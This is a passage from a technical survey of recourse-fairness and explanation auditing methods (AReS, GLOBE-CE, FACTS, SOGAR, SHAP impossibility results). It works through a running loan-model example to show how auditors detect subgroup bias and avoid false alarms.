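AReS also adds up costs over rules instead of people, which can hide a recourse bias. The two rules above have a total cost of 4. A single rule that tells everyone without a steady job to find one would also reverse every refusal, at a total cost of 3, so AReS would select it. That summary would not show that people outside the district have a lower-cost option. The user can avoid this problem by asking for a split by district, since each area then needs its own rule and the lowest-cost one outside the district concerns income.

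Rawal and Lakkaraju tested AReS on 7,214 defendants in the COMPAS data, 1,000 German loan applicants and 18,876 defendants in bail cases. The table shows how often the recommended change reversed the decision.

| Model | COMPAS | German credit | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.4% | 78.2% | 96.8% |
| Random forest | 72.4% | 39.9% | 97.1% |
| Logistic regression | 99.5% | 99.6% | 100% |

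In all nine cases, the changes AReS found had a lower average recourse cost than those found by methods designed for individuals, and its success rate was the highest or within half a percentage point of the highest. But the average covers only people for whom the change worked. For the random forest on the credit data, the changes failed for 60% of people, so comparing groups by the average cost for the other 40% could easily mislead.

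Rawal and Lakkaraju also asked 21 people to look for a racial bias in a model that made one group change twice as many features. Of those who saw an AReS summary, 90% noticed a bias and 70% described it correctly. Of those who saw averages of individual counterfactuals, 20% noticed a bias and nobody described it correctly. The test favoured AReS because the model was itself a two-level set of recourse rules, the form AReS produces. A follow-up with 36 other people used ordinary models. For a neural network, 56% described the bias correctly with AReS and 11% with averages. For a logistic regression, 67% did so with AReS and 44% with averages.

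Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that AReS can hide real biases, especially against small subgroups, and can also indicate biases that do not exist. They recommend using it to decide whether a model needs closer analysis, not as proof of unfairness.

### One direction for each group

A rule that prescribes the same change for a whole subgroup has to suit the person furthest from approval. Either everyone else does more than necessary, or the change fails for some people. GLOBE-CE (Global & Efficient Counterfactual Explanations) avoids this by fixing only the direction of change, δ, and letting the distance *k* vary from person to person:

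*x*′ = *x* + *k*δ.

If the direction is "more savings and less debt", for instance, one applicant may need a small step and another a large one. The method works as follows:

1. Draw many random directions and scale them all to the same cost.
2. Apply each one to every refused member of the group, and keep the one that reverses the most refusals.
3. For each person, find the smallest *k* that works and record its cost.
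4. If one direction leaves too many people without recourse, add others that reach them.

An auditor runs this method for each group and compares the costs. The method also works for categorical features, even though nobody can move 40% of the way from one type of bank account to another. Ley and colleagues prove that, for these features, stretching a direction is equivalent to adding if-then rules one at a time. On the German credit data, rules that moved people to one particular account status reversed 81.2% of refusals at a cost of 1. Adding rules about telephones and employment raised this to 93.9%, at an average cost of 1.12.

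Ley and colleagues compared the two methods on four data sets. These are the results for neural networks, with coverage meaning the share of refusals that the method reversed:

| Data | AReS: coverage, cost, time | GLOBE-CE: coverage, cost, time |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 51%, 2.31, 101 s | 66%, 1.53, 7 s |
| German credit | 73%, 1.6, 2,712 s | 85%, 1.2, 2 s |
| Credit card defaults | 7%, 1.0, 7,984 s | 98.5%, 1.3, 4 s |
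| Home equity loans | 5%, 1.0, 9,999 s | 93%, 4.3, 5 s |

AReS's lower costs in the last two rows cover only the 5–7% of people it helped, who were probably the easiest cases, so they are not an advantage. The implementation also caused part of the gap in coverage. Ley and colleagues' faster version of AReS reached 99.8% coverage on the credit card data, though at an average cost of 4.2.

### What 24 people concluded from the summaries

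Ley and colleagues then tested whether people could identify recourse bias from each kind of summary. They recruited 24 participants with a background in AI and some knowledge of post hoc explanations, and randomly assigned half to AReS and half to GLOBE-CE. After a short tutorial, each participant saw summaries of two models, said whether each model's recourse was biased, and explained their answers.

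A further question checked whether participants had understood the concepts. Three people in the AReS group and four in the GLOBE-CE group got it wrong, and the researchers excluded them. They then dropped one more AReS participant so that each group had eight.

The first model was the decision tree described above, with its decision bias against women and recourse bias against men. Both groups saw the same rules, but the GLOBE-CE version added the cost of each rule and the share of people it applied to. The second model was a support vector machine, a type of classifier. Because this one was linear, the researchers could calculate the true minimum costs. They had added an artificial "foreign worker" feature to the home equity data and made recourse more costly for foreign workers.

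| Model | Response | AReS | GLOBE-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Reported a bias | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Decision tree | Described it correctly | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Support vector machine | Reported a bias | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Support vector machine | Described it correctly | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Without the shares, the tree's rules make women look worse off, because women have the longest list of required changes. The AReS version did not show that this list applied to only one in ten of the women who were refused. The result is striking, but it concerns what a summary displays, and AReS could print the same two numbers next to its rules.

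The second model tested the search itself. AReS recommended changes with higher costs than necessary, which obscured the difference between the groups, and seven of its eight users found the bias hard to describe. GLOBE-CE's costs were close to the true minimum. In the loan model, if a summary recommends that refused outsiders find a steady job, the cost is 3 in both areas and the summary hides the recourse bias. Overstating only one group's costs could also make the summary show a bias that the model does not have. With eight users in each study group, a difference as large as 4 to 0 would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the evidence from the second model is much weaker than the evidence from the first.

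### Several definitions of fair recourse

Averages can mislead even when every cost is correct. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that promotes employees of two races at the same rate. Among ten people it turns down, five of each race, the average recourse cost is 2 for the first race and 2.2 for the second. The second average is higher only because one person has a cost of 6. If nobody can realistically manage more than 2, then 80% of those turned down in the second group can still get promoted, compared with 60% in the first, so by this measure the bias is against the first group.

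Their method, FACTS, therefore applies several definitions of fairness. Some let each person choose the action that suits them best. Others treat the group as a whole and look for a single action, such as a training programme, that works for enough of its members. This is how some of the definitions apply to the loan model if the only possible actions are gaining a high income and gaining a steady job:

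| What must be equal | Outside the district | Inside the district |
|---|---|---|
| Share of refused people with some way to get approved | 100% | 100% |
| Number of actions that work for at least 70% | 2 | 1 |
| Share who can get approved at a cost of at most 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Share who can get approved at a cost of at most 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Lowest cost of an action that works for at least 70% | 1 | 3 |
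| Average recourse cost | 1 | 3 |

The lender is fair by the first and fourth definitions and unfair by the others. The main advantage of the first two definitions is that they do not use costs.

FACTS also searches for the subgroups where recourse is most unequal:

1. Find combinations of features that are common among the refused members of both protected groups, such as men and women. Collect possible changes from combinations that are common among approved people.
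2. For each subgroup, try every change that involves only the features in its description, and measure how often it works for each protected group.
3. Score the subgroup by each definition, and rank all the subgroups.

When the district is the protected feature, the first step of FACTS skips high earners without a steady job, because the lender refuses them only inside the district. FACTS would include them in the broader subgroup of people without a steady job, but the only change it would test for that subgroup is getting a steady job, which works for everybody. An auditor has to compare the lender's decisions directly to discover that applicants outside the district who give the same answers need no recourse.

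Kavouras and colleagues ran FACTS on a logistic regression that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, treating a prediction of lower earnings as the unfavorable outcome. One subgroup consisted of white people in their forties who had never married and did not live in a family. Getting married would have changed the prediction for 70.5% of the women, but no action would have changed it for at least 70% of the men. This made the subgroup the most unfair when men and women were compared by the effort required for an action that works for 70% of them. It ranked 2,950th when they were compared by the share who could change their prediction through any action, and counted as fair when they were compared by average effort.

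The choice of threshold matters just as much. Among salespeople in their forties, becoming a manager worked for 40% of the men, but no action worked for even 30% of the women. This subgroup ranked first for bias at a threshold of 30% but counted as fair at 70%, because no action worked for 70% of either sex.

Kavouras and colleagues take such disagreements as evidence that the definitions capture different kinds of difficulty. That is reasonable, but having several definitions also lets a lender pick a favourable one after seeing the results. The rankings contained more than 10,000 subgroups, some with only about 1% of the refused men or women, so some will have ranked near the top by chance. An auditor should choose the definition in advance and check the top subgroups on new data.

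### Individual, group and global counterfactuals in one framework

Later methods treat the size of the group as something to adjust. In Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, person *n* moves to

*x*ₙ′ = *x*ₙ + *k*ₙ · *d*₍g₍ₙ₎₎,

where *g*(*n*) is the group that the person belongs to, *d* is that group's direction and *k*ₙ is the person's own distance. With one group for each person this gives ordinary local counterfactuals, and with one group for everybody it gives GLOBE-CE's form. The algorithm starts with as many directions as people. It then adjusts the directions, distances and group memberships together, with a penalty that reduces the number of groups.

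Another penalty keeps the results plausible by discouraging combinations of features that are rare among people with the desired outcome, but this can make the changes larger. On a simple artificial data set, the global version changed people's features by an average distance of 0.48, compared with 0.25 for GLOBE-CE, although both reversed nearly every decision. The method also needs the model's gradients.

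Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024) show in *GLANCE* that an auditor cannot simply pick a few of the best individual counterfactuals, because the easiest action that works for two people may not be the easiest for either of them. GLANCE therefore generates several actions for each small cluster of similar people, merges clusters whose members or actions are alike, and chooses one action for each remaining cluster.

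Choosing a single summary also means deciding how much effort to ask of people in order to help more of them. Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning*, instead compute all the best compromises between effort and failure rate. Their method, SOGAR, divides refused people with a small decision tree and assigns one action to each leaf. It returns every tree that no other tree of the permitted size beats on one measure while at least matching it on the other.

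SOGAR found 4,142 such trees on the same income data, using a model that gave the unfavourable prediction to 86.5% of women and 55.1% of men. In 96.4% of the trees, the sum of cost and failure rate was higher for women. The gap was narrowest among trees with low failure rates and high costs. GLOBE-CE and GLANCE produce solutions of that kind, so an auditor using only one of them would underestimate the gap. The full set took about 20 minutes to compute, whereas GLANCE's single solution took about half a minute.

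Other researchers have moved away from summarising individual changes. *DISCOVER* (2026) looks for a change in the distribution of a whole population. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) uses definitions from FACTS as goals for generating counterfactuals, so that similar people and different groups receive comparable advice. This method may suit a lender that wants to treat applicants consistently, but it is risky in an audit. In the loan model, advising everyone to get a steady job would equalise the advice without removing the model's bias.

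### Assumed costs and the cheapest change

All the cost comparisons depend on assumed numbers. Suppose a high income costs *i* and a steady job costs *j* in the loan model. The cost is then the smaller of the two for refused outsiders and *j* for refused residents, so the gap is max(0, *j* − *i*). The gap is 2 with the costs used here, but with the same model it would be 0 if a steady job were no harder to get than a high income.

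The cost of the same change can also differ between groups. If a new employer in the district cut residents' cost of finding a steady job to 0.5, the recourse bias would be against outsiders. Barrainkua and colleagues make the same point about students told to retake a test, which is a much smaller burden for those who can afford tutoring. Ley and colleagues consider the problem unsolved and say that accurately modeling one person's difficulties might require invading their privacy. They assign a cost of one point to each change of category or step between intervals. SOGAR uses the largest shift in percentile rank, which at least reflects how common each value is but doesn't measure effort either.

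FACTS can count the available actions instead of measuring how hard each one is, but the result then depends on how the auditor lists the actions. If the lender's form had three high-income brackets instead of one, outsiders would have four options and residents would still have one. The measured unfairness would triple even though the lender's treatment of applicants had not changed.

The search can fail even with agreed costs. GLOBE-CE chooses a direction by how many refusals it reverses at a fixed cost. If that cost is 3, either a high income or a steady job would reverse the refusal for every refused outsider, and the method may choose the job. It would then report a cost of 3 in both areas and miss the bias.

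Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, measured how the search method affects gaps between groups, using 3,357 counterfactuals from five data sets, three types of model and three search methods. What-If, which uses the most similar approved person in the training data as the counterfactual, produced significantly larger gaps against disadvantaged groups. An evolutionary search that can create new combinations of features brought the gaps in distance close to zero. The type of model had no significant effect, although its effect on the distance gaps was close to significant (p = 0.058, compared with 0.014 for the search method).

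Cavus and Yardimci conclude that the evolutionary search is the fairest. For an auditor, it matters more that some of What-If's gaps come from the search and not from the model. They also find that making decisions fairer does not guarantee fairer recourse. Giving training examples different weights brought approval rates closer together in several cases, but the average gap in distance rose from 0.0076 to 0.0121. Both gaps are small, since the largest possible distance is 1.

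Any change to a person's features that reverses the model's decision gives only an upper limit on that person's recourse cost, since another change may have a lower cost. An auditor can therefore run several searches and keep the lowest-cost valid change for each person. For linear models, the integer program of Ustun and colleagues can prove that no allowed action has a lower cost. Without such a proof, a gap in recourse cost between two groups may only mean that the search came closer to the true minimum for one of them.

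## What has been proved about the limits of each kind

Larger samples and better searches would fix some of the failures described so far. Researchers have proved theorems about others, which would remain even if every explanation were computed exactly. Unless the user already knows that the model is simple, most local explanations of one person's prediction guarantee nothing about how the model treats other people. Some global explanations are easier to compute than their local counterparts, but they can leave out the feature that disadvantages a subgroup.

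### What an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask how far an explanation narrows down the model's possible behaviour. The user starts with a set *F* of models that could have made the decision, such as all decision trees. Learning the prediction for an input *x*₀ narrows *F* to *F*ₚ, the models that make that prediction. Learning the explanation narrows *F*ₚ to *F*ₑ, the models that would also produce that explanation.

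The two sets are compared by drawing a random sample of other inputs and listing, for each set, every combination of outputs that a model in the set could give across the sample. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples, there is some chance that the list for *F*ₑ lacks a combination that is on the list for *F*ₚ.

We can picture each possible model as a curve on a sheet of paper. The prediction fixes a point that every remaining curve must pass through, and a gradient explanation also fixes the slope at that point. If there is a limit on how sharply the curves can bend, the slope also restricts where they can go nearby. Without a limit, a curve can have the right slope at the point and then go anywhere.

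In the loan model, there are 256 ways to approve or refuse the eight types of applicant. Knowing that the lender refused the applicant with a high income, no steady job and a home in the district leaves 128 possibilities. Knowing the counterfactual, that she would get the loan if she had a steady job, leaves 64. The counterfactual is informative because one applicant in eight belongs to the type it describes. If the form recorded exact incomes, a counterfactual would show the decision for only one exact income, which a random applicant would almost certainly not have.

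Günther and colleagues prove the following for tabular data with continuous features:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions, all polynomials | functions with limits on their slope and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | trees of any depth | trees up to a fixed depth |
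| Anchor with precision 1 | | trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | trees of any depth, all differentiable functions | trees up to a fixed depth |
| Closest counterfactual | | trees of any depth, all differentiable functions |

The proofs of the negative results work by changing a model at inputs that affect the explanation but are not in the sample. For gradients, it is enough to change the model in a tiny ball around *x*₀. SHAP values depend on much more of the input space, but only through the model's average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with *x*₀. A random sample almost never contains such an input, so a deep tree can produce the required SHAP values and still give any outputs on the sample.

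The result even covers additive models built from deep trees. For these models, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, but only at this person's value of the feature, and the contribution may be completely different at a slightly higher value.

Closest counterfactuals and perfect anchors avoid this limit because they describe whole regions of inputs. If a counterfactual is the closest one, every input closer to the user's own gets the same decision as the user. In practice, most counterfactual searches do not prove that they have found the closest one, and the anchor algorithm estimates precision from samples.

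The theorem's definition of "informative" is very strict. Suppose an anchor has a precision of 0.95 and an auditor draws 20 applicants who meet its conditions. On average, 19 of them will get the predicted decision, which most people would call useful information. The anchor is still uninformative under the theorem's definition because, whichever 20 applicants the auditor draws, some tree with the same anchor and precision gives all 20 the opposite decision. But the lender chose its model before the auditor drew the sample, and for any one such model the chance that all 20 applicants are exceptions is 0.05²⁰.

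### Many local explanations

The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that no anchors overlap. Each explanation constrains the model only on a part of the input space, which can be arbitrarily small. The theorem therefore also applies to a global ranking made by averaging SHAP values, since the average cannot rule out any model that the values themselves allow.

By the same standard, an auditor could learn nothing about the next applicant from 1,000 loan decisions. The auditor could still use them to estimate the approval rate to within about three percentage points, and could estimate an average SHAP value equally well from a large sample. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions for future work.

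A precise average can still measure the wrong thing. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero for every person in the data even though the model uses it. A small example shows how. Suppose that a model gives these scores, and that only the four types in bold exist, in equal numbers:

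| | Young | Middle-aged | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 3 | **−1** | 3 |
| Middle income | **0** | 0 | **0** |
| High income | −3 | **1** | −3 |

Among middle-aged people, a high income adds 2 points compared with a low one. Yet SHAP, under the usual assumption that features are independent, gives income a value of zero for all four types. For a middle-aged person with a low income, revealing income before age raises the expected score by 1, because the calculation includes young and old people with low incomes, who do not exist. Revealing income after age lowers the expected score by 1, so the two effects cancel when SHAP averages them.

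To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the missing combinations appear too. They prove that a feature can be dropped with little effect on the output if its SHAP values have a small average size on the shuffled data. In the example, the average size of income's SHAP value becomes 0.5, but all of it comes from the four corner cells, so a large average may reflect only combinations that no real person has. Even when the average is small, the feature could still have a large effect on a small subgroup.

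### When attributions are no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user can learn from a feature's score how the output would respond to a change in that feature. This is a narrower question than the one Günther and colleagues ask. Their theorem covers methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients, whose scores are complete (they sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output) and linear. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

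Suppose that a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as income increases, and decides by looking only at the attribution. Let sensitivity and specificity be the worst-case chances of a correct answer for rising and falling models respectively. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

which a coin toss also achieves. The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness fixes the score as the output minus the average. An output of 5 and an average of 3 give a score of +2, whether the output is rising or falling at that point.

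The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range in question. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not. The theorem does not cover the loan model's yes/no features, although SHAP's +0.5 for the refused applicant's income is misleading in a similar way.

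A worst-case theorem might apply only to contrived models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They tested whether attributions could identify which direction of change would raise the output, and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method did well on images. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, so they provide little evidence of whether a saliency map can pick out a larger object.

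Bilodeau and colleagues also argue that gradients reliably answer such questions for small enough changes. This is compatible with the result of Günther and colleagues, because how small the change must be depends on the model, which the user does not know.

The recommended alternative is to query the model directly. For a model with ten features, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, that a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%. This assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change. The number of queries needed also grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

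### How much data an auditor needs

A lender could also make up its explanations. In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024), the auditor sees only a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations. Each explanation is a region around the applicant and a simple classifier meant to match the model there. The auditor wants to estimate how many of these classifiers disagree with the model for more than a chosen share of the people in their region.

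To check an explanation, the auditor needs other applicants from the region that the explanation covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor with enough data can succeed, and that the number of applicants needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. The refused applicant's anchor covers a quarter of all applicants, so it is easy to check.

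Regions can be far smaller when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres in *d* dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a fraction 3¹⁻ᵈ of the data. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. The spheres are artificial, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think explanations of images are just as narrow.

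The lower bound is for the worst case and requires continuous data. It does not cover SHAP, which doesn't specify a region. It also assumes the auditor can't choose inputs. An auditor who can query the model could generate realistic applicants inside a region instead of waiting for them to appear.

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who can choose inputs, knows what type of model the lender uses and receives truthful answers. The auditor wants to know whether changing a particular feature, such as district, can ever change the decision. For a linear classifier, one counterfactual is enough if it is the nearest input by straight-line distance that gets a different decision. Reaching that input changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the model uses the district exactly when the counterfactual changes it.

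How much an auditor learns from a counterfactual explanation depends on the distance measure used to find it. With the sparse distance that Wachter and colleagues prefer, the counterfactual would usually change only one feature, so the auditor would learn little about the others. In the worst case, anchors may give the auditor no information beyond the predictions, although they considerably reduced the number of queries in experiments.

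The auditor can also test any type of model without explanations, by comparing its decisions on random pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature of interest. If a share ε of all pairs get different decisions, about (1/ε)·log(1/δ) random pairs are enough to find such a pair with probability 1 − δ. In the loan model, the district changes the decision in one pair out of four, so 11 random pairs are enough to detect this with over 95% probability. If the district changed the decision in only one pair in a thousand, the auditor would need about 3,000.

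### Reasons for one decision and for the whole model

*The Query Channel* (2026) proves that the randomly masked inputs LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on may carry too little information to recover a good explanation, even when one exists and is simple. Other limits concern computing time.

A sufficient reason for one input is a set of features whose values determine the decision, whatever values the other features take. For the refused applicant, job history and district form such a set. A global sufficient reason must determine the decision for every input. In the loan model, only the full set of three features does so, because each feature changes the decision for some applicant. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that there is always exactly one minimal global sufficient reason. It contains every feature that can change the decision for some input, which for a real model may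 be nearly all of them.

Researchers therefore often accept a set that usually settles the decision. The local relevance of a set *K* for an input *x* is the precision of the anchor that fixes the features in *K* at their values in *x*. Global relevance is the average of this precision over all inputs *x*. In the loan model, the values are:

| Features in *K* | Local relevance for the refused applicant | Global relevance |
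|---|---|---|
| none | 0.375 | 0.531 |
| income | 0.25 | 0.563 |
| district | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| job history | 0.75 | 0.813 |
| income, district | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| income, job history | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| job history, district | 1 | 0.875 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

Adding income to job history lowers the local relevance from 0.75 to 0.5, whereas adding a feature never lowers the global relevance. Each set of features sorts applicants into groups. Adding a feature can split a group further, which can make decisions less uniform in one part of the group, but not on average.

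Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, use this property to find a minimal global reason, a set of features that reaches a required relevance but would fall short if any one were removed. Their algorithm starts with all the features and repeatedly drops the one whose loss reduces relevance the least, until dropping any other would bring relevance below the required level. For local reasons, this algorithm can stop too early, because removing two features together may keep relevance high enough even when removing either one alone would not.

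The algorithm takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. It also takes polynomial time for any model that makes predictions quickly, if the inputs come from a fixed data set. Finding a minimal local reason is NP-hard for decision trees with independent features, and for neural networks and tree ensembles with inputs from a fixed data set, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for these cases unless P = NP. For decision trees, the problem is hard because exceptions are allowed; a minimal local reason without exceptions can be found in polynomial time.

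A global reason that is easy to compute may still not help an auditor find bias. With a threshold of 0.85, the loan model has two minimal global reasons: job history with income, and job history with the district. The algorithm may return the first, which omits the district. With a threshold of 0.8, job history alone is enough. Bassan and colleagues prove that the number of minimal global reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features, so an auditor who sees only one cannot assume that the features it omits are unimportant.

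### Guarantees tied to a small sample

*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* criticises guarantees that hold only for a fixed data set, because such a data set covers a tiny part of the possible inputs. With thirty yes/no features, 10,000 records contain less than 0.001% of the possible combinations. A set of features that determines the model's decisions on those records may miss interactions that appear elsewhere. The paper's method allows every combination of feature values and looks for the most relevant set of at most *k* features.

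It treats approval as +1 and refusal as −1, and splits the model into components, one for each combination of features. The squares of the components add up to 1, and

global relevance of *K* = ½ · (1 + sum of the squares of the components that involve only features in *K*).

In the loan model, the square is 9/16 for job history and 1/16 for each of the other seven components, including a constant. For job history and district, the relevant squares add up to 12/16, which gives the 0.875 in the table. The algorithm estimates the large components by querying the model, discards features with little influence and tries every set of up to *k* of the remaining features. With high probability, the relevance of the set it finds is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible. The running time is polynomial in the number of features but grows exponentially with *k*.

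The method's advantage is clearest when features matter only in combination. In one artificial test, a greedy search that adds one feature at a time stopped too early in 28 of 30 runs with three or more relevant features, while the new method found the right set every time. On nine real data sets, the new method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for the greedy search. But the relevance of the greedy search's sets was always within 0.018 of the best, and the search took less than a second, while the new method took up to 41 minutes.

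The guarantee was weak in these experiments because the tolerance was 0.35, while even an empty set has a relevance of at least 0.5. The researchers also used a hundredth of the queries that the theorem requires.

The method also assumes that features are independent. For a network trained on the COMPAS data, the features selected were three yes/no ones: being over 31, having more than two prior offences and being under 25. Their combined relevance was 0.862, but that figure includes imaginary people who are both over 31 and under 25. A fixed data set avoids this problem because it contains only real people, but it may include very few from a small subgroup.

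### Real models and exploratory use

A trained model's output may change much more smoothly than that of the arbitrary functions the negative theorems allow. A user needs evidence of this smoothness to rely on it, and Günther and colleagues suggest supplying such information with the explanation. The depth would be enough for a single decision tree, but a limit on the depth of each tree is not enough for a model that adds up many trees, because enough one-question trees can reproduce the additive models for which SHAP is uninformative. The guarantee for the regional method R-LOCO also assumes a certain model structure.

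Some of the impossibility results also concern requirements that an audit doesn't have to meet. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, because equally accurate models can rely on different features. An auditor of one finished model doesn't need a ranking that stays the same across models. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that an AI system that performs well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful. They recommend explaining only the parts that matter for the application. In a lending audit, those parts would include any difference in how the lender treats one district.

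Explanations used for exploration need no guarantee, as Günther and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who suspects from a LIME explanation that a classifier relies on snow can edit the snow out of some photos and run the classifier again. Even an uninformative explanation can suggest the right test, and the model's new outputs then provide the evidence. An applicant who receives the same kind of explanation in a refusal letter usually can't run such a test.

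## How both kinds are combined to find subgroup bias

Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate subgroup bias with an imaginary model that diagnoses men from their symptoms and women from their ID numbers. The explanation of one man's diagnosis would look sensible, while the explanation of one woman's would show that the model used her ID number, but not whether it treats other women the same way. An auditor therefore needs evidence about both single cases and the whole group.

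One case is not enough to establish that a pattern persists. In the loan model, changing only the district reverses the decision for one type of resident in four, the high earner without a steady job. An auditor who tries this change on five randomly chosen residents has a 24% chance, (3/4)⁵, of seeing no reversal. Rarer biases are easier to miss. If a bias affects 4% of decisions, there is a 44% chance that 20 random cases will include no example of it. Even if the auditor finds one reversal among five residents, that result is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 70%.

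Averaging over many cases gives a better estimate of a feature's effect, but opposite effects in different groups can cancel out. Comparing outcomes between groups can reveal a gap, but not its cause. Suppose one lender penalises a district where many members of a minority live, while another approves everyone with a steady job, which members of the minority are less likely to have. Both lenders could approve 55% of minority applicants and 70% of other applicants. Measuring outcomes is still essential, because a model's owner can make its explanations look harmless.

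### A full search on the loan model

Suppose that 80% of the district's residents and 20% of people outside it belong to a minority. The two areas are equally large, and income and job history do not depend on group. The lender's form does not include group membership, so the auditor has to get that information elsewhere.

The search starts with outcomes. The lender approves half of the applicants inside the district and three quarters of those outside, so the approval rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 75% = 55% for the minority and 70% for everyone else. A rule of thumb from US employment law, the four-fifths rule, treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Here the ratio is 79%. The auditor now knows that there is a gap, although the model never sees group membership, and can look for its source by comparing the two groups among similar applicants:

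| Applicants compared | Minority approved | Others approved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55% | 70% | 15 |
| Low income | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| High income | 60% | 90% | 30 |
| Steady job | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| No steady job | 10% | 40% | 30 |
| Inside the district | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Outside the district | 75% | 75% | 0 |

Only the split by district removes the gap on both sides. The minority does worse because more of its members live in the district, not because the lender treats them differently from their neighbours.

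The next step is to split the effects of the other features by district. A high income raises the approval rate from 50% to 100% outside the district, but inside it the rate is 50% at either income. A steady job helps in both areas. This regional explanation adds the mechanism, which is that the lender ignores income inside the district. It does not yet show who loses a loan as a result, since half of the high earners in the district have a steady job and get approved anyway.

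To find out which refusals depend on the address, the auditor has to look at individual residents. A refused resident with a low income would also be refused outside the district, so her address is not the reason. A refused resident with a high income would get the loan if she lived outside the district. The two types are equally common, so the address decides the outcome for half of the refused residents.

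Finally, the auditor draws a new sample of applicants and runs the kind of paired test that Yadav and colleagues analysed, changing only the district on each form. A quarter of the pairs get different decisions, and the version inside the district is always the one refused, so the district itself changes decisions. The auditor can then check whether this effect explains the whole of the original gap. A quarter of the district's residents lose a loan because of their address, which amounts to 20% of the minority and 5% of everyone else. The difference is 15 points, the same as the original gap. A smaller difference would have meant that there was another cause to find.

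The auditor cannot run the same test on group membership, because the model has no such input. Even if it did, changing only that input would miss harm that comes through correlated features, as *FlipTest* (2019) points out. *FlipTest* instead pairs members of one group with similar members of the other using optimal transport, a technique for matching two populations with as little change as possible. In the loan model, the best matching pairs 60% of the minority with somebody outside the district who has the same income and job history. A quarter of those pairs get different decisions, which again comes to 15% of the minority. The auditor can find the pattern through matching, but still needs the paired test on the district to establish the cause.

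Real data also show why the search has to reach individuals. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that 8.0% of decisions on a standard income data set would change if the person's protected attributes were different. In 0.9% of decisions, the person would have advanced if not for those attributes. A person's group was a poor predictor of whether their decision would change. In the loan model, it does not predict this at all, because switching only the district would reverse the decision for a quarter of the minority and a quarter of everyone else. Most of the minority's reversals would be approvals, while most of the others' would be refusals. Picking out people who narrowly missed the threshold is not enough either, since a close decision is not necessarily biased.

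### False alarms from searching many subgroups

The loan model has one district and a handful of splits, but an auditor of a real model may compare hundreds of subgroups, and some will differ by chance. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulates an audit of 1,000 people in 26 separate groups. If the model treats all the groups alike, testing each one at the usual 5% threshold gives a 74% chance of at least one false alarm. With thirty yes/no features, pairs of answers alone define 1,740 subgroups, and about 87 of them would look significant at that threshold even if the model had no bias. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, call it "hardly surprising" that a search across many groups and measures finds some disparity.

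The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes it for groups that do not overlap and warns that overlapping ones, such as Black women and Latina women, need more care. The correction's guarantee still holds for overlapping groups, because it only adds up the chances of each false alarm, but it is then stricter than necessary and misses more real biases. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) instead repeats the search on many simulated data sets that contain no bias. A subgroup counts as significant only if its score exceeds the highest score in 95% of those searches. This detects far more real biases than Bonferroni but multiplies the computing time by the number of simulated data sets.

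Cherian and Candès distinguish flagging a group from certifying that a model treats it acceptably. A false certificate does more harm than a false flag, so they require all certificates to be valid at once. They achieve this with the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by redrawing the data:

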